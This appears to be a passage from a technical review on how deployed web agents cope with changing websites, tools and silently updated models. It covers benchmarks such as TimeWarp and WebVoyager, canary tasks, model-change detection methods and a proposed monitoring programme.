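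Passing the test doesn't prove that the skill works either, because the test checks the skill's text without running the procedure. If farekit 2.4.0 has renamed the function that fetches fares, a repair with the right version number will pass and the agent will still fail. New login methods are especially hard to repair, since the skill may need new steps as well as a new value. In a breakdown by type, SkillGuard repaired none of the three cases of this kind.

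Larger updates are harder still. In *Repo2Skill-Evo*, Duan, Shi and colleagues (2026) gave six models the official code changes from 105 software releases and asked them to update skills written for the previous release. A typical release made 92 lines of the skills obsolete. Models were scored on changing the obsolete lines and leaving valid ones alone. Their F1 scores ranged from 29.9% to 69.7%, with Claude Opus 4.6 the highest. On the 20 hardest releases, naming the affected files raised the average from 32.8% to 45.0%, though the models still had to work out which lines were wrong. Stronger models released since then may do better.

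### Testing memories by interaction

An agent may also rely on its own records of past events. *GLOVE* (Yin and Du, 2026) describes a system that checks such memories by acting in the current environment. Each memory contains a situation, an action and an outcome. For example, a memory might record that pressing "Continue" on the passenger form opened the payment page. If the same action now opens a login page, GLOVE compares this outcome with the stored ones. After a set number of surprising outcomes in a row, it repeats the action, deletes the contradicted memories and stores the new results.

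If a page always responds the same way, one repetition is enough. If its response varies, Yin and Du show that the following number of repetitions, α, is sufficient:

α ≥ 2(K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / ε²

Here K is the number of possible outcomes, ε is the acceptable total error in their estimated probabilities, and δ is the acceptable chance of exceeding it. With two outcomes, an error of at most 10 percentage points in each probability (ε = 0.2) and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the formula gives 220 repetitions. Fewer are often enough, and GLOVE starts with a small number, but even 20 test bookings would be too many for an airline.

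Yin and Du tested GLOVE in a simulated shop where the agent had to press the right button after "Buy Now", then changed which button was right. An agent with a simple memory, running on GPT-4o, fell from 85% success to zero after the change. With GLOVE, it stayed at 85%. Each figure comes from only 20 rounds, and Yin and Du designed the changes. The experiment therefore shows that the method can work, but not how often it would help on real sites.

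Another experiment shows why deliberate checks can be necessary. On a grid with hidden holes, a move that had become dangerous later became safe again. An agent that replaced old memories with its latest experience never tried that move in 381 actions, so it missed the second change. It completed none of 20 rounds, while an agent with GLOVE completed 15. Similarly, a travel-booking agent that stops visiting an airline's site after being blocked will not find out when the airline lifts the block.

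GLOVE can test things that no public registry lists, such as what happens after a login. Unlike SkillGuard, it normally detects a change only after the agent has acted on an outdated memory, and its tests can do harm. For example, pressing "Buy" again as a test could buy a second ticket. For such actions, GLOVE has a slower mode that stops using the contradicted memory and waits for evidence from later tasks. In the grid experiment, this mode delayed recovery from the 26th to the 32nd round after one change and from the 45th to the 54th after another.

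Neither mode can detect a change that leaves every observed outcome the same. United's ban on AI agents is such a change until the airline cancels a booking. SkillGuard would also miss the ban if the skill contained nothing about permission. To catch it, the operator would have to add a contract stating that the airline allows agents to book, and check it against the airline's terms.

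## Do changed websites make web agents fail?

A broken contract shows an operator that a procedure is out of date, but the agent may still finish its task by another route. To measure how often changed websites make agents fail, researchers have to change a site and keep everything else the same. *TimeWarp* describes such an experiment on purpose-built sites. Researchers who test agents on live websites also leave a record of change, because they have to decide what to do with tasks that no longer work.

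### Six versions of the same site

The researchers built an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each in six versions. Versions 1 to 5 imitate designs from about 2000 to 2025, and version 6 is a minimal design used as a control. In the oldest version of the encyclopedia, the search box is at the bottom of the page and long articles have no table of contents. In the newest version of the news site, visitors have to click an icon before typing a search, and the newest version of the shop shows pop-up advertisements.

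All six versions use the same stored articles and products, and the researchers set the same 231 goals in each, such as finding a fact or ordering a product. The model and the correct answers also stay the same, so any difference in scores beyond chance comes from the version. On a live site, by contrast, an airline might redesign its form, raise its prices and drop a route in the same month, and any of these could lower an agent's score.

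The researchers used 128 of the goals for training and 103 for testing. The table shows the percentage of test goals completed, averaged over three runs for the models:

| | v1 | v2 | v3 | v4 | v5 | v6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 VL 8B, page structure | 20.7 | 22.0 | 24.6 | 27.5 | 19.4 | 23.9 |
| Qwen-3 VL 8B, marked screenshots | 2.6 | 4.5 | 7.8 | 21.4 | 14.2 | 21.0 |
| Qwen-3 4B, no extra training | 22.0 | 18.4 | 19.4 | 20.7 | 18.8 | 23.0 |
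| Qwen-3 4B, trained on v1 | 23.0 | 19.1 | 16.5 | 15.2 | 9.7 | 12.9 |
| Qwen-3 4B, trained on v1 to v5 | 31.7 | 30.4 | 31.7 | 31.3 | 31.0 | 29.7 |
| People | 97.1 | 97.1 | 97.1 | 97.1 | 97.1 | 97.1 |

Qwen-3 VL 8B is a small model that can read text and images. Its success varied by 8.1 points between the best and worst versions when it read the page structure (a text outline of the page's elements), and by 18.8 points when it read screenshots with a label on each element.

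Only the second spread is clearly larger than chance would produce. Each of a model's success rates comes from 309 attempts (103 goals, three times each). If the true rate were 23% on every version, the best and worst of six measured rates would differ by about 6 points on average, and one time in twenty they would differ by almost 10 points or more. The real chance variation is probably smaller, because an agent solves some goals every time and others never. Even so, a spread of 8.1 points is weak evidence that the version mattered.

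A small spread can also mean that an agent almost always fails. With plain screenshots, the same model completed 0.6% of the goals and varied by only one point. But success rate doesn't fully explain the spread. With marked screenshots, Gemma-3 12B completed about as many goals as Qwen-3 VL 8B (11.0% against 11.9%) but varied by only 7.4 points.

The researchers also counted goals that an agent solved on at least one version and failed on at least one other. For Qwen-3 4B without extra training, this was 75.3% of the goals. They attribute these failures to the version, but luck could produce almost as many. If an agent's chance of solving a goal is 20% on every version and it tries once on each of the six versions, the chance that it solves the goal at least once and fails at least once is 1 − 0.8⁶ − 0.2⁶, or 74%. To separate the effect of the version from luck, the researchers would also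 have to run the agent six times on one unchanged version.

The human result looks more uniform than it would if people had tried every goal on every version. They first attempted each goal on one randomly chosen version, then retried the goals they had missed, and some harder ones, on all six. The 97.1% is therefore good evidence that the goals remain achievable on every version, but not that people find all the versions equally easy.

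### Training on one version

After training on version 1, the oldest website design, Qwen-3 4B scored 23.0% on that version and progressively less on newer ones, down to 9.7% on version 5. This drop is too large to be chance, but some versions may be harder than others, and comparing the trained model with the untrained one helps account for this. The trained model scored one point higher than the untrained model on version 1 and 9.1 points lower on version 5.

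*TimeWarp* concludes that agents fail more often the more a website changes. The evidence for a steady decline comes mainly from this one model. Two other models trained on version 1 also did worst on version 5, but their scores didn't fall with each version. Llama-3.1 8B's score, for example, rose from 12.0% on version 3 to 17.8% on version 4.

Training on versions 1 to 5 raised Qwen-3 4B's success rate to between 30% and 32% on those versions and to 29.7% on version 6, which it had not trained on. Some of this gain may come from having about five times as many training examples, but their variety probably helped too.

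The paper also gives a mathematical bound on how badly a trained model can do on a new version:

L(new) ≤ L(old) + d(old, new)

Here L is the model's average error in imitating the training examples, and d is the largest difference in error between the two versions for any model of the kind considered. The bound follows directly from the definition of d, and calculating d requires data from the new version. An operator therefore can't use the bound to predict whether next month's redesign will break an agent, and has to test the agent on the new site.

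### Small models and large redesigns

The tested models have 4 to 12 billion parameters and are far weaker than the best agents of late 2026, so their percentages don't apply to those agents. GPT-5, which produced the training examples, was the only stronger model in the experiment. It completed 757 of 768 tasks (98.6%) across the six versions, but it followed plans that people had refined, and the published procedure also gives it the expected answers. In small trials without the human refinement, it succeeded 60% to 70% of the time. A strong model can evidently operate all six designs once it knows what to do, but these figures don't measure how often a redesign would make it fail without that help.

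The sample of sites is also limited, with no social network, document editor or government portal. The researchers rebuilt the old designs from archived copies. They found no article pages from the 2001 encyclopedia, so they extrapolated them from its main page. Successive designs of the shop are five or ten years apart, while a live site may change one button at a time.

A small change to a website can still matter if it affects a button the agent needs. The researchers trained three text-reading models to copy actions recorded on version 6. On the news site, the models averaged about 5% on version 5 and more than 20% on every other version. The search icon in version 5 is a likely cause, because a model that has learned to type straight into a search box will not find one there.

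*Back to Basics* suggests that new controls would cause web agents the most trouble if they required dragging or drawing. Its researchers tested ten small open models on 369 tasks across 65 invented websites and judged each step separately. The models completed only 12.4% of the steps that involved dragging a slider or drawing a signature, compared with 38.0% of the next-hardest kind. The test included only 17 dragging or drawing steps, each tried by all ten models, and the sites didn't change during it. But if an airline replaced a box for typing a maximum price with a slider, a small model would probably fail more often.

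One difficult step can make an agent fail a long task. In the same test, the success rate on tasks with n steps was close to 0.62ⁿ, where 62% is the average success rate on one-step tasks. A stronger agent that completes each of five steps 95% of the time would finish 77% of its tasks. If a redesign lowered its success rate on one step to 50%, it would finish only 41%.

### Tasks that expire on the live web

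In *WebCanvas*, Pan, Kong and colleagues (2024) re-examined Mind2Web, a collection of web tasks, about a year after its release. Of the 780 tasks they selected, 96 (12%) had expired because the websites had changed. They had already left out tasks tied to particular dates or times, so none of the 96 expired just because a travel date had passed. They discarded another 142 tasks because the wording was ambiguous or success was hard to define.

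*An Illusion of Progress?* (2025) also sampled the original Mind2Web, and found that 47% of 650 randomly drawn tasks were invalid or outdated. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 12% expired share from a year earlier, because the later sample didn't exclude date-bound tasks and its count includes tasks where only the recorded route is outdated.

Pan and colleagues also monitored the 542 tasks they retained. They recorded a person's clicks and entries for each task, repeated them on the live site at intervals, and received a report when a step no longer worked. They made 18 repairs in three months. Repeated checks measure change more directly than a single check after a year because they narrow down when each task broke.

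Some evidence suggests that changes to live sites hurt trained models. MindAct, a model trained in 2023 on saved Mind2Web pages, got 44.3% of steps right on saved pages, while GPT-4 got 28.4%. On the live sites in 2024, MindAct completed 25.5% of the required steps and GPT-4 completed 41.1%. The comparison covers only 40 tasks, and the two tests score steps differently. The saved-page test gives credit only for the recorded route, so GPT-4 may have lost points for valid alternatives. Changes to the sites are therefore only one possible reason the ranking reversed.

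### How exclusions hide drift

Researchers who test agents on WebVoyager have removed very different numbers of its 643 tasks. *Emergence WebVoyager* collected the practices of earlier teams, and the table adds three later ones:

| Evaluation | Tasks kept | Tasks removed |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-E (2024) | 643 | 0 |
| Convergence (2025) | 640 | 3 |
| Skyvern 2.0 (2025) | 635 | 8 |
| Fara-7B (2025) | 595 | 48 |
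| Browser Use (2024) | 588 | 55 |
| *RMSWeb* (2026) | 588 | 55 |
| *Back to Basics* (2026) | 536 | 107 |

Google's Project Mariner and OpenAI's Operator also removed tasks, but their developers didn't say how many.

These numbers don't measure how many tasks had expired. Browser Use called its 55 removed tasks "impossible", but the audit in *Emergence WebVoyager* found that many were only difficult. *RMSWeb* uses a list based on the Browser Use set, with the same number removed, and describes the missing tasks as outdated. *Back to Basics* removed impossible tasks along with tasks that the researchers' university network blocked, which doesn't mean that the websites had changed, and its main text doesn't separate the two groups.

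Removing broken tasks keeps a comparison of agents fair, because every agent would fail them, but it hides the drift from an operator. Suppose an agent solves 80 of 100 tasks in January. By June, ten tasks have become impossible, including eight that the agent used to solve. The agent still solves the other 72, so its score on the remaining 90 tasks is still 80%, but its users can now complete only 72 of the original 100.

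Papers also exclude different tasks, which makes their scores hard to compare. For example, an agent that solves 500 of the 643 WebVoyager tasks scores 78%. Removing 55 of the tasks it fails raises its score to 85%, and removing 107 instead raises it to 93%.

A published score on some of the tasks implies a range for the full set, from the score if the agent failed every missing task to the score if it solved them all. The smaller *RMSWeb* model scored 86.4% on 588 tasks, so its score on all 643 would be between 79.0% and 87.6%. The paper also cites a score of 90.6% on 595 tasks for an agent that uses GPT-5, which implies a range of 83.8% to 91.3%. These ranges overlap, so the two scores don't establish which agent would do better on the full set. The teams also tested at different times and judged success differently.

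Rewriting tasks causes similar problems. More than 75 WebVoyager tasks contain fixed dates. The Agent-E team added eight months to each date, but many teams don't report how they handled the dates. A later date can make a task harder, because the agent may have to click through more months in a calendar. Rewriting also explains part of the gap between the 87% that OpenAI reported for Operator and the 68.6% that *Emergence WebVoyager* measured on 535 tasks. That paper replaced easy tasks with harder ones and required the agent to stay on the named site, so the lower score isn't evidence that websites had changed.

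Researchers can also hide drift by adjusting the agent. *RMSWeb* found that its browser's custom name triggered Cambridge Dictionary's bot defences, so it ran the site's 43 tasks without the name. This tested how well the model could use the site, but an operator who kept the custom name might have lost access to all 43 tasks.

### Writing a canary task

A canary task is a fixed task with a known correct outcome, which an operator runs repeatedly to see whether the agent still succeeds. The problems of live benchmarks suggest how to write one, although the rules that follow are a proposal and not a tested method. For the travel agent, a canary could read:

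> On Example Air's website, find a return flight from London to Rome for one adult, leaving 28 days from today and returning 7 days later. Continue to the payment page and stop there. Report both dates and the total price.

The task names the website because an agent could otherwise get the answer elsewhere. *An Illusion of Progress?* reports that a simple program solved 51 of 100 WebVoyager tasks by searching Google and opening one result. An agent that can complete a canary task through Google will keep passing it after the airline's own form breaks. An agent will also keep passing a broken site's canary if the answer is in the model's training data, as a film's release date might be.

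The task wording also defines where the agent should stop. WebVoyager uses the word "book" in hotel tasks that only require finding a hotel, which leaves both the agent and the person checking it unsure what counts as success.

Relative dates prevent the task from expiring, and 28 days is a whole number of weeks, so a canary that runs every Tuesday always searches for a Tuesday flight. The difficulty can still vary. On 1 May, the departure date is still in May, but on 20 May it is in June, so the agent may have to move the calendar forward a month. The operator should therefore save the actual dates with each result, and run the canary from the same country each time, because some sites change their layout, language or cookie notices by location.

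The correct price will change, so the operator shouldn't store a fixed one. A program can compare the agent's answer with the price on a saved copy of the payment page and check that the dates match the request. This is usually safer than asking a language model to judge success. According to *Emergence WebVoyager*, automatic judges of WebVoyager tasks disagree with people in 20% to 40% of cases. Programmed checks are often possible, and *TimeWarp* has them for 229 of its 231 goals.

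Checking intermediate steps helps locate a failure. Pan and colleagues define "key nodes" as steps that every successful route must pass through. For this canary, the key nodes could be the search results, the passenger form and the payment page. Pan and colleagues prefer to recognise these steps by web address, because addresses often stay the same when the layout changes. An operator should still save a copy of each page, since a redesign can change the addresses too.

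### Setting a baseline

A canary is most useful if the agent nearly always passes it before anything changes. If the agent normally succeeds only 20% of the time, five failures in a row could easily happen by chance.

If an operator chooses canary tasks because they succeeded in a single run, the success rate will appear to decline even if no website has changed. Suppose an operator tries 100 tasks, each with a 70% chance of success, and keeps the 70 that succeed. Only about 49 of those will succeed on the next run. The operator should choose the tasks first and then measure the baseline with new runs.

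If an agent succeeds at the canary 95% of the time and runs it once a day, it will fail about 18 times a year by chance. If it runs the canary three times a day and the operator responds only when at least two runs fail, there will be about three false alarms a year. A change that lowers success to 50% would trigger either alarm on half of all days, so the extra runs remove most false alarms without delaying detection. This assumes that the three runs fail independently. Spacing them through the day helps, because a one-hour outage could otherwise make all three fail.

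### Retiring a canary

When a canary keeps failing, a person should try the same task by hand. People completed nearly all the *TimeWarp* goals on designs that span about 25 years, so a person's success is a good sign that the task is still possible. What happens next depends on what the person finds:

| Finding | Record | Action |
|---|---|---|
| The task works by a new route | Agent failed after a site change | Keep the canary and repair the agent |
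| The site has removed the feature | Task expired | Retire the canary |
| The site serves the person but refuses the agent | Access blocked | Keep the canary and run it less often |
| The instructions or the check are wrong | Faulty test | Correct it and give it a new name |

Difficult tasks should stay because the canary is meant to detect difficulty for the agent, and blocked tasks should stay because the site may lift the block. When retiring a task, the operator should keep the dates of its last success and first failure, the reason for retiring it, and the saved pages.

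*Emergence WebVoyager* recommends that maintainers formally remove a task when it becomes impossible and recalculate every earlier score without it, so that agents remain comparable over time. An operator can do the same but should also publish the result for the original set. In the earlier example, the June report would give the score as 72 of the 90 tasks still possible and 72 of the original 100, and note that ten tasks had expired.

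A replacement canary needs its own name and baseline. If Example Air stops flying to Rome and the operator switches to Milan, the first Milan result shouldn't continue the Rome series, because the new route may have more flights, a different form or an extra question about luggage. If the airline announces the change in advance, the operator can run both canaries for a few weeks before the old one ends and measure the difference.

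## Telling a changed environment from a changed model

Failing canary tasks don't by themselves show that the websites have changed, because a provider can change a model without changing its name. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) describes how DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" for nineteen months across ten releases.

An operator can reduce this risk by requesting a snapshot, which is a fixed version with its own identifier, instead of an alias, which the provider can point to a newer version. All nine providers that Abraham and Bucknall examined offered versioned identifiers, but only five documented how to request a snapshot, and two published a list of the snapshots behind their aliases. None gave outsiders a way to verify that the model it served was the one it had evaluated.

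### ChatGPT in March and June 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT at the time, on the same mathematics questions, sensitive questions, programming problems and visual puzzles. Because the questions stayed the same, the differences in their answers came from the models.

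The mathematics test had 500 questions of the form "Is 17077 a prime number?", with an instruction to think step by step. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%. GPT-4 also stopped showing its steps, and its average response shrank from 821 characters to about four.

However, all 500 numbers were prime, so a model that couldn't recognise primes would score 100% if it always answered "yes" and zero if it always answered "no". Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, therefore tested the same snapshots on 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. They found that GPT-4 almost always answered "prime" in March and "composite" in June, and that GPT-3.5 did the reverse. They concluded that the models' answering habits had changed, and that the original study contained no evidence of lost ability.

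Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers to their test. GPT-4's accuracy still fell, this time from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June. The June score is about what a model would get by always answering "composite". If the results for primes stayed the same, the March score implies that GPT-4 got about 70% of the composites right, which is hard to reconcile with nearly always answering "prime". The choice of composites may explain the difference. Narayanan and Kapoor excluded numbers with a factor below 30, so that a model couldn't succeed by looking at the last digit. About two-thirds of all composites between 1,000 and 20,000 are even or end in 5. It is therefore unclear how well the March version could tell primes from composites in the first place.

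The programming result raises a similar problem. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, apparently because the June version put formatting marks around the code. Narayanan and Kapoor object that the test penalised these marks without checking whether the code inside was correct. But they acknowledge that a change in a model's behaviour can break a product, and an agent that passes code straight to another program would fail because of the marks. The distinction between changed formatting and lost ability matters most for the repair, since an operator can strip out formatting marks in minutes but may have to replace a model that can no longer write the code.

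A repeated test should therefore include questions with different correct answers. If every canary for the travel agent has an available flight, an agent that always reports a flight will pass, so some canaries should ask for a route that the airline doesn't fly. The operator should also score the answer separately from its format, and keep the full response in case the scoring rule is wrong. Wording each task in several ways would also help. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) noted in a later talk that slightly different prompts could bring back an ability that seemed lost.

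An average score can also hide changes in individual answers. On the visual puzzles, GPT-4 improved by about two percentage points overall but failed some puzzles it had solved in March. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models, recommends calculating the share of test requests whose outcome (such as answering, refusing or authorising an action) differs between two versions. This measure misses a wrong price in an otherwise normal answer, so the operator has to check correctness as well. The framework also pairs a fixed set of test requests with a fresh set, because users' requests change.

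### Detecting a change in a served model

Monitoring a model with benchmark questions is expensive, and small changes to the model may not affect the score. Comparing samples of its output from two dates is cheaper. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) counts how often two responses to the same prompt have the same token (a word or part of a word) in the same position. If responses from the same date match more often than responses from different dates, the model has probably changed.

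To check that the difference isn't due to chance, the researchers can use a permutation test. They mix the two samples, split them at random many times, and count how often a random split produces a difference as large as the real one. With 25 prompts and about ten responses to each, their method had a median power of 77.4%, so it detected a typical change about three times in four. The changes were watermarks (hidden patterns in the text) and versions of the model that stored its numbers less precisely to save money. In summer 2024 the researchers also compared 31 commercial services with Meta's published Llama models, and 11 differed. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

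A model computes a probability for every possible next token, and some providers return the highest ones. These probabilities contain far more information than the text. If the probability of a token falls from 40% to 37%, an operator who sees only the text needs about 4,000 responses from each of the two dates being compared to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. An operator who sees the probabilities can detect it from a handful of requests. A single request isn't enough because server load makes the probabilities fluctuate slightly.

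*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that sends the single letter "x", requests one token, and compares the average probabilities from two periods. The researchers monitored 189 services every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per service per year. They counted only very large shifts, so they probably missed smaller ones. No provider confirmed a change. Two declined to give details and two didn't reply. The test works only on services that return probabilities, and only 23% of those the researchers could contact did.

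In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) detect changes to a model using only the text of its responses. They set the model's temperature, which controls randomness, to zero, so that it should always choose the most probable token. Then they look for "border inputs", prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied and the response still varies. Even a tiny change to the model can break the tie, so that the model gives the same response every time.

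1. Send many very short prompts three times each, and keep five that produce different responses.
2. Send each of the five another 50 times to record its normal mix of responses.
3. At every later check, send each prompt three times and compare the responses with that mix.

The researchers found border inputs for 78% of 131 services. They checked 53 services daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One of these changes matched the public changelog of Together AI, a hosting company, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different model.

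The table compares the methods on models that the researchers deliberately altered, sometimes by a single step of extra training. AUC is the chance that a method gives a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one, so guessing would give 0.5. The costs are for hourly checks at GPT-4.1 prices. The last row comes from a later experiment with more models, so its AUC isn't strictly comparable with the others.

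| Method | AUC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 algebra questions | 0.88 | $332 |
| Comparing samples of output | 0.67 | $146 |
| Token probabilities | 0.92 | $0.14 |
| Border inputs | 0.90 | $2.20 |

Checking more often produces more false alarms. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate, run every hour, would raise about 438 alarms a year for a model that never changed. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) describes a remedy that works like betting. The operator starts with one unit of imaginary money, bets against "no change" at each observation, and raises an alarm when the money reaches 20 units. If the model hasn't changed and the bets are fair, the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 5%, however long the monitoring lasts.

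*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that accumulates evidence in a related way. It sends 800 short requests every few hours and compares the responses with a baseline. When the researchers changed a model they hosted themselves, the monitor detected a new model family, a new version, different serving software and lower numerical precision at the next check. It took 18 checks to detect a change in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6.

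A provider may also send only some requests to a cheaper model. *API-TAIL* (2026), by TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test that counts responses the advertised model would have been very unlikely to produce. With 200 requests, costing less than $0.16, the test had at least a 69% chance of detecting that 10% of requests went to another model in 13 of 16 cases. In one of the other three, it never detected the substitution. Its false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on services believed to be honest. Adapted versions of two older tests, including the one by Gao and colleagues, detected nothing in the same comparison after the researchers set the tests' thresholds to tolerate honest differences in settings. The new test requires a copy of the advertised model, so it can't check a closed model such as GPT or Claude.

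None of these alarms identifies the cause of a change. When Leshin and colleagues' monitor raised one for the hosting company Parasail, the company confirmed that it had switched hardware after a machine failed. The alarms also don't show whether a change affects the agent's work, which the operator can measure only by running the agent.

### Crossing two models with two environments

Suppose the travel agent's success fell from 80% in March to 78% in June, and both its model and the websites changed in between. If the operator still has access to the old model and has stored the old environment, there are four combinations to test:

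| | Old environment | New environment |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 80% | 70% |
| New model | 84% | 78% |

The new environment lowered the old model's success by 10 points and the new model's by 6, an average of 8. The new model was better by 4 points in the old environment and by 8 in the new one, an average of 6:

- Environment effect: ((70 − 80) + (78 − 84)) / 2 = −8
- Model effect: ((84 − 80) + (78 − 70)) / 2 = +6

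Together these give the observed fall of 2 points. An operator who saw only the 80% and the 78% might conclude that little had changed, even though the websites had become much harder for the agent and a better model had offset most of the loss.

The environment effect is −6 points for the new model and −10 for the old one, so the changed sites affect the new model less. Statisticians call this 4-point difference an interaction. Because of it, no single way of dividing the 2-point fall between environment and model is correct for every purpose. Changing the environment first and then the model gives −10 for the environment and +8 for the model. The opposite order gives −6 for the environment and +4 for the model, and averaging the two orders gives −8 and +6. An operator could also report the interaction separately, with −10 for the environment, +4 for the model and +4 for the interaction.

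The best figure to use depends on the decision. The −10 is the change the operator would have seen if it had kept the old model. The −6 is the loss in success that the new model could recover if the sites changed back. The averages are a reasonable summary for a report, but the operator should publish all four percentages so that readers can calculate the other figures.

The comparison also needs many runs. With 100 independent runs in each combination, the 95% interval for the environment effect is about −8 ± 8 points, so it just includes zero. With 400, the margin falls to about 4 points. Estimating the interaction with the same margin would take about 1,600 runs in each combination. Using the same tasks in all four combinations usually narrows these intervals, because differences in difficulty between tasks then cancel out.

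### When a combination is missing

Providers retire old models, and in 2023 Narayanan and Kapoor noted that OpenAI kept snapshots for only a few months. Another host may keep a model longer than its provider does. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, while Amazon's hosting service listed it until 10 September, according to Abraham and Bucknall. But a different host may use other filters or hardware, so the operator should check that the model performs there as it did before using it.

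If the old model becomes unavailable before anyone tests it on the new sites, the operator can't measure the 70%. The operator can still run the new model on the stored environment and get 84%, which splits the fall into +4 for the model and −6 for the environment. If the old model is still available but nobody stored the old environment, the operator can measure the 70% but not the 84%, and the fall splits into −10 for the environment and +8 for the model. The operator needs both measurements to calculate the interaction or the averages.

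A stored environment may also be incomplete. In a replay, the agent runs against stored captures instead of the live sites. Even if these captures fully record the pages' execution, they may include only the pages that the old agent opened. If the new model clicks a different link, the replay may have no page to show.

Suppose this happens in 10% of the new model's runs on the old environment, and all of those runs would otherwise have succeeded. Counting them as failures lowers the success rate from 84% to 74%. The average environment effect then appears to be −3 instead of −8, and the model effect +1 instead of +6. The two still add up to −2, so checking the total would not reveal the error. If the operator records these runs as unknown, the success rate lies between 74% and 84%, and the environment effect between −8 and −3.

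Replays can also be easier than live sites, for example because they don't block automated visitors. If the operator compared a replay of the March environment with the live sites in June, this difference would look like environmental drift. The operator should therefore store the June environment too and compare the two replays, then run the agent separately on the live sites to see what the replay leaves out.

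Finally, the agent may have changed in other ways. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, complained for six weeks in spring 2026 that its work had worsened. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that the underlying models had not changed. On 4 March, Anthropic had reduced the agent's default reasoning effort. Willison (2026) quotes the company's account of a second change, on 26 March, in which a bug kept deleting the agent's earlier thinking and made it seem forgetful. According to Anthropic, an instruction to be brief, added on 16 April, reduced the quality of the code. The changes affected different users at different times, and the company's own tests didn't reproduce the problems at first.

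Someone comparing only models and environments would have missed these effects or attributed them to the model or the environment. *AI Assurance* (2026), a guide to testing AI systems, recommends isolating each change when a model and its prompt change together. The operator therefore needs dated copies of the agent's instructions, settings and memory. The operator should also restore the same memory before every run, because an agent that learns during the first run has an advantage in the second.

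If the instructions changed along with the model and the environment, a full comparison has eight combinations instead of four, or sixteen if the memory changed too. At 400 runs each, sixteen combinations would take 6,400 runs. An operator who can't do that many could use the new instructions and memory in every run and vary only the model and the environment. The result would apply to the agent as it is now, but would not fully explain why its success had changed since March.

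## A proposed monitoring programme for deployed agents

An agent can depend on terms, tools, packages and pages at once, but each study so far has measured only one or two of these. The programme proposed here combines the studies' methods so that an operator can track everything a single agent uses. Researchers have tested most of its parts separately, but nobody has tested the whole programme. The travel agent's figures are invented.

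### Build the list from the agent's logs

The sampling frame is a list of every page, tool, package and set of rules the agent used in the past year, with the number of times it used each. A year is long enough to include seasonal dependencies, such as a ski resort's booking page. Suppose the travel agent's list has 400 entries.

Logs are a better source for the list of dependencies to monitor than a public list of popular sites, because they show how often the agent uses each one. The operator has to add the terms and robots.txt file of every listed site, since an agent can break a site's terms without opening them, in which case they won't appear in the logs. The list should also include tools that the model could have chosen but didn't, because a change in their descriptions may alter its choice. Failed requests should count as use, because otherwise a site that blocks the agent would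 eventually drop off the list.

Compiling the list may take work. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report by the US standards agency NIST, describes fragmented logs as a barrier to monitoring. If the browser, the tools and the model keep separate logs, the operator can give each task a number that appears in all three.

### Hash everything and sample some of it

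Each time the agent uses a dependency, its software should clean the content it received and store a hash of the result. This puts no extra load on servers, because the agent has already fetched the content. For a page of fares, the hash should cover the form and its labels but not the prices, which change constantly. For an MCP server, it should cover the tool definitions, which the registry doesn't store.

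The programme must clean text the same way every time before hashing it. Bharti's scanner removed surrounding spaces before hashing a description, but a later analysis hashed the raw text. As a result, 34 of the 781 descriptions that seemed to have changed were in fact unchanged.

Hashes miss silent changes and differences between locations, so the operator also needs a random sample for closer study. The travel agent's operator could include all ten of the busiest dependencies and one in five of the other 390, for a total of 88. To choose the 78, the operator can separate new dependencies from old ones, sort each group by owner, and take every fifth entry from a random starting point. Each of the 390 then has the same chance of selection, and the sample covers many owners.

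Age matters because new registry entries change more often than old ones. Changes also depend on the owner, since owners differ greatly in how often they make changes and often change several things at once. In Bharti's data, the ten publishers with the most changes made 17.7% of all changes, while about three-quarters of the 11,900 publishers made none. When Wang and colleagues counted only one server per hostname, their November figure for the share of servers that supported only the old connection method fell from 72.9% to 68.3%.

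The sample becomes a fixed panel. Wang and colleagues first tried their method on 50 servers, then excluded those from the main sample so the trial could not influence the results. Each month, the operator should add a random sample of new dependencies as a separate group with its own start date. Without these additions, the panel would miss much of the change, since about half of the registry servers that later changed had joined after Bharti's ranking.

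A dependency that disappears should stay in the panel. Bharti recorded 778 cases in which a server disappeared from the registry and came back, and in 43 of them (5.5%) the entry had changed.

### Store captures from two locations

Every week, the operator stores a raw copy and a cleaned copy of each dependency in the panel. If a faulty selector misses some text, the operator can recover it from the raw copy. The operator also needs one starting copy of each of the other 312 dependencies, to compare with a new copy if the hash changes.

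One of the two captures should come from the agent's own network under its usual name, because many sites refuse visitors that only imitate a known agent. The other should come from an ordinary browser in a different place. If only the agent's capture fails, the site may be blocking the agent. If both fail, the site is probably down or has moved. If both succeed but differ, the site may have regional versions or be testing a new design. Wang and colleagues sent all their requests from one environment, so they treated a failed connection only as an observation at that moment, not as proof that the server was gone.

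Every failure goes into the record with its date and type, such as "login required", "refused" or "unreachable".

### From a changed hash to a judged change

The programme uses cheap checks first and leaves the expensive ones for what remains:

1. Compare the dependency's hash with that of the last version checked. If it has changed, capture the dependency again.
2. Compute a diff of the cleaned copies, and set the change aside if only noise differs.
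3. Check whether the change violates an environment contract, using the method that Fan and colleagues developed for agent skills.
4. Have a frozen language model label the change as one of layout, tool, data or rules, and have people audit a random sample of its labels.

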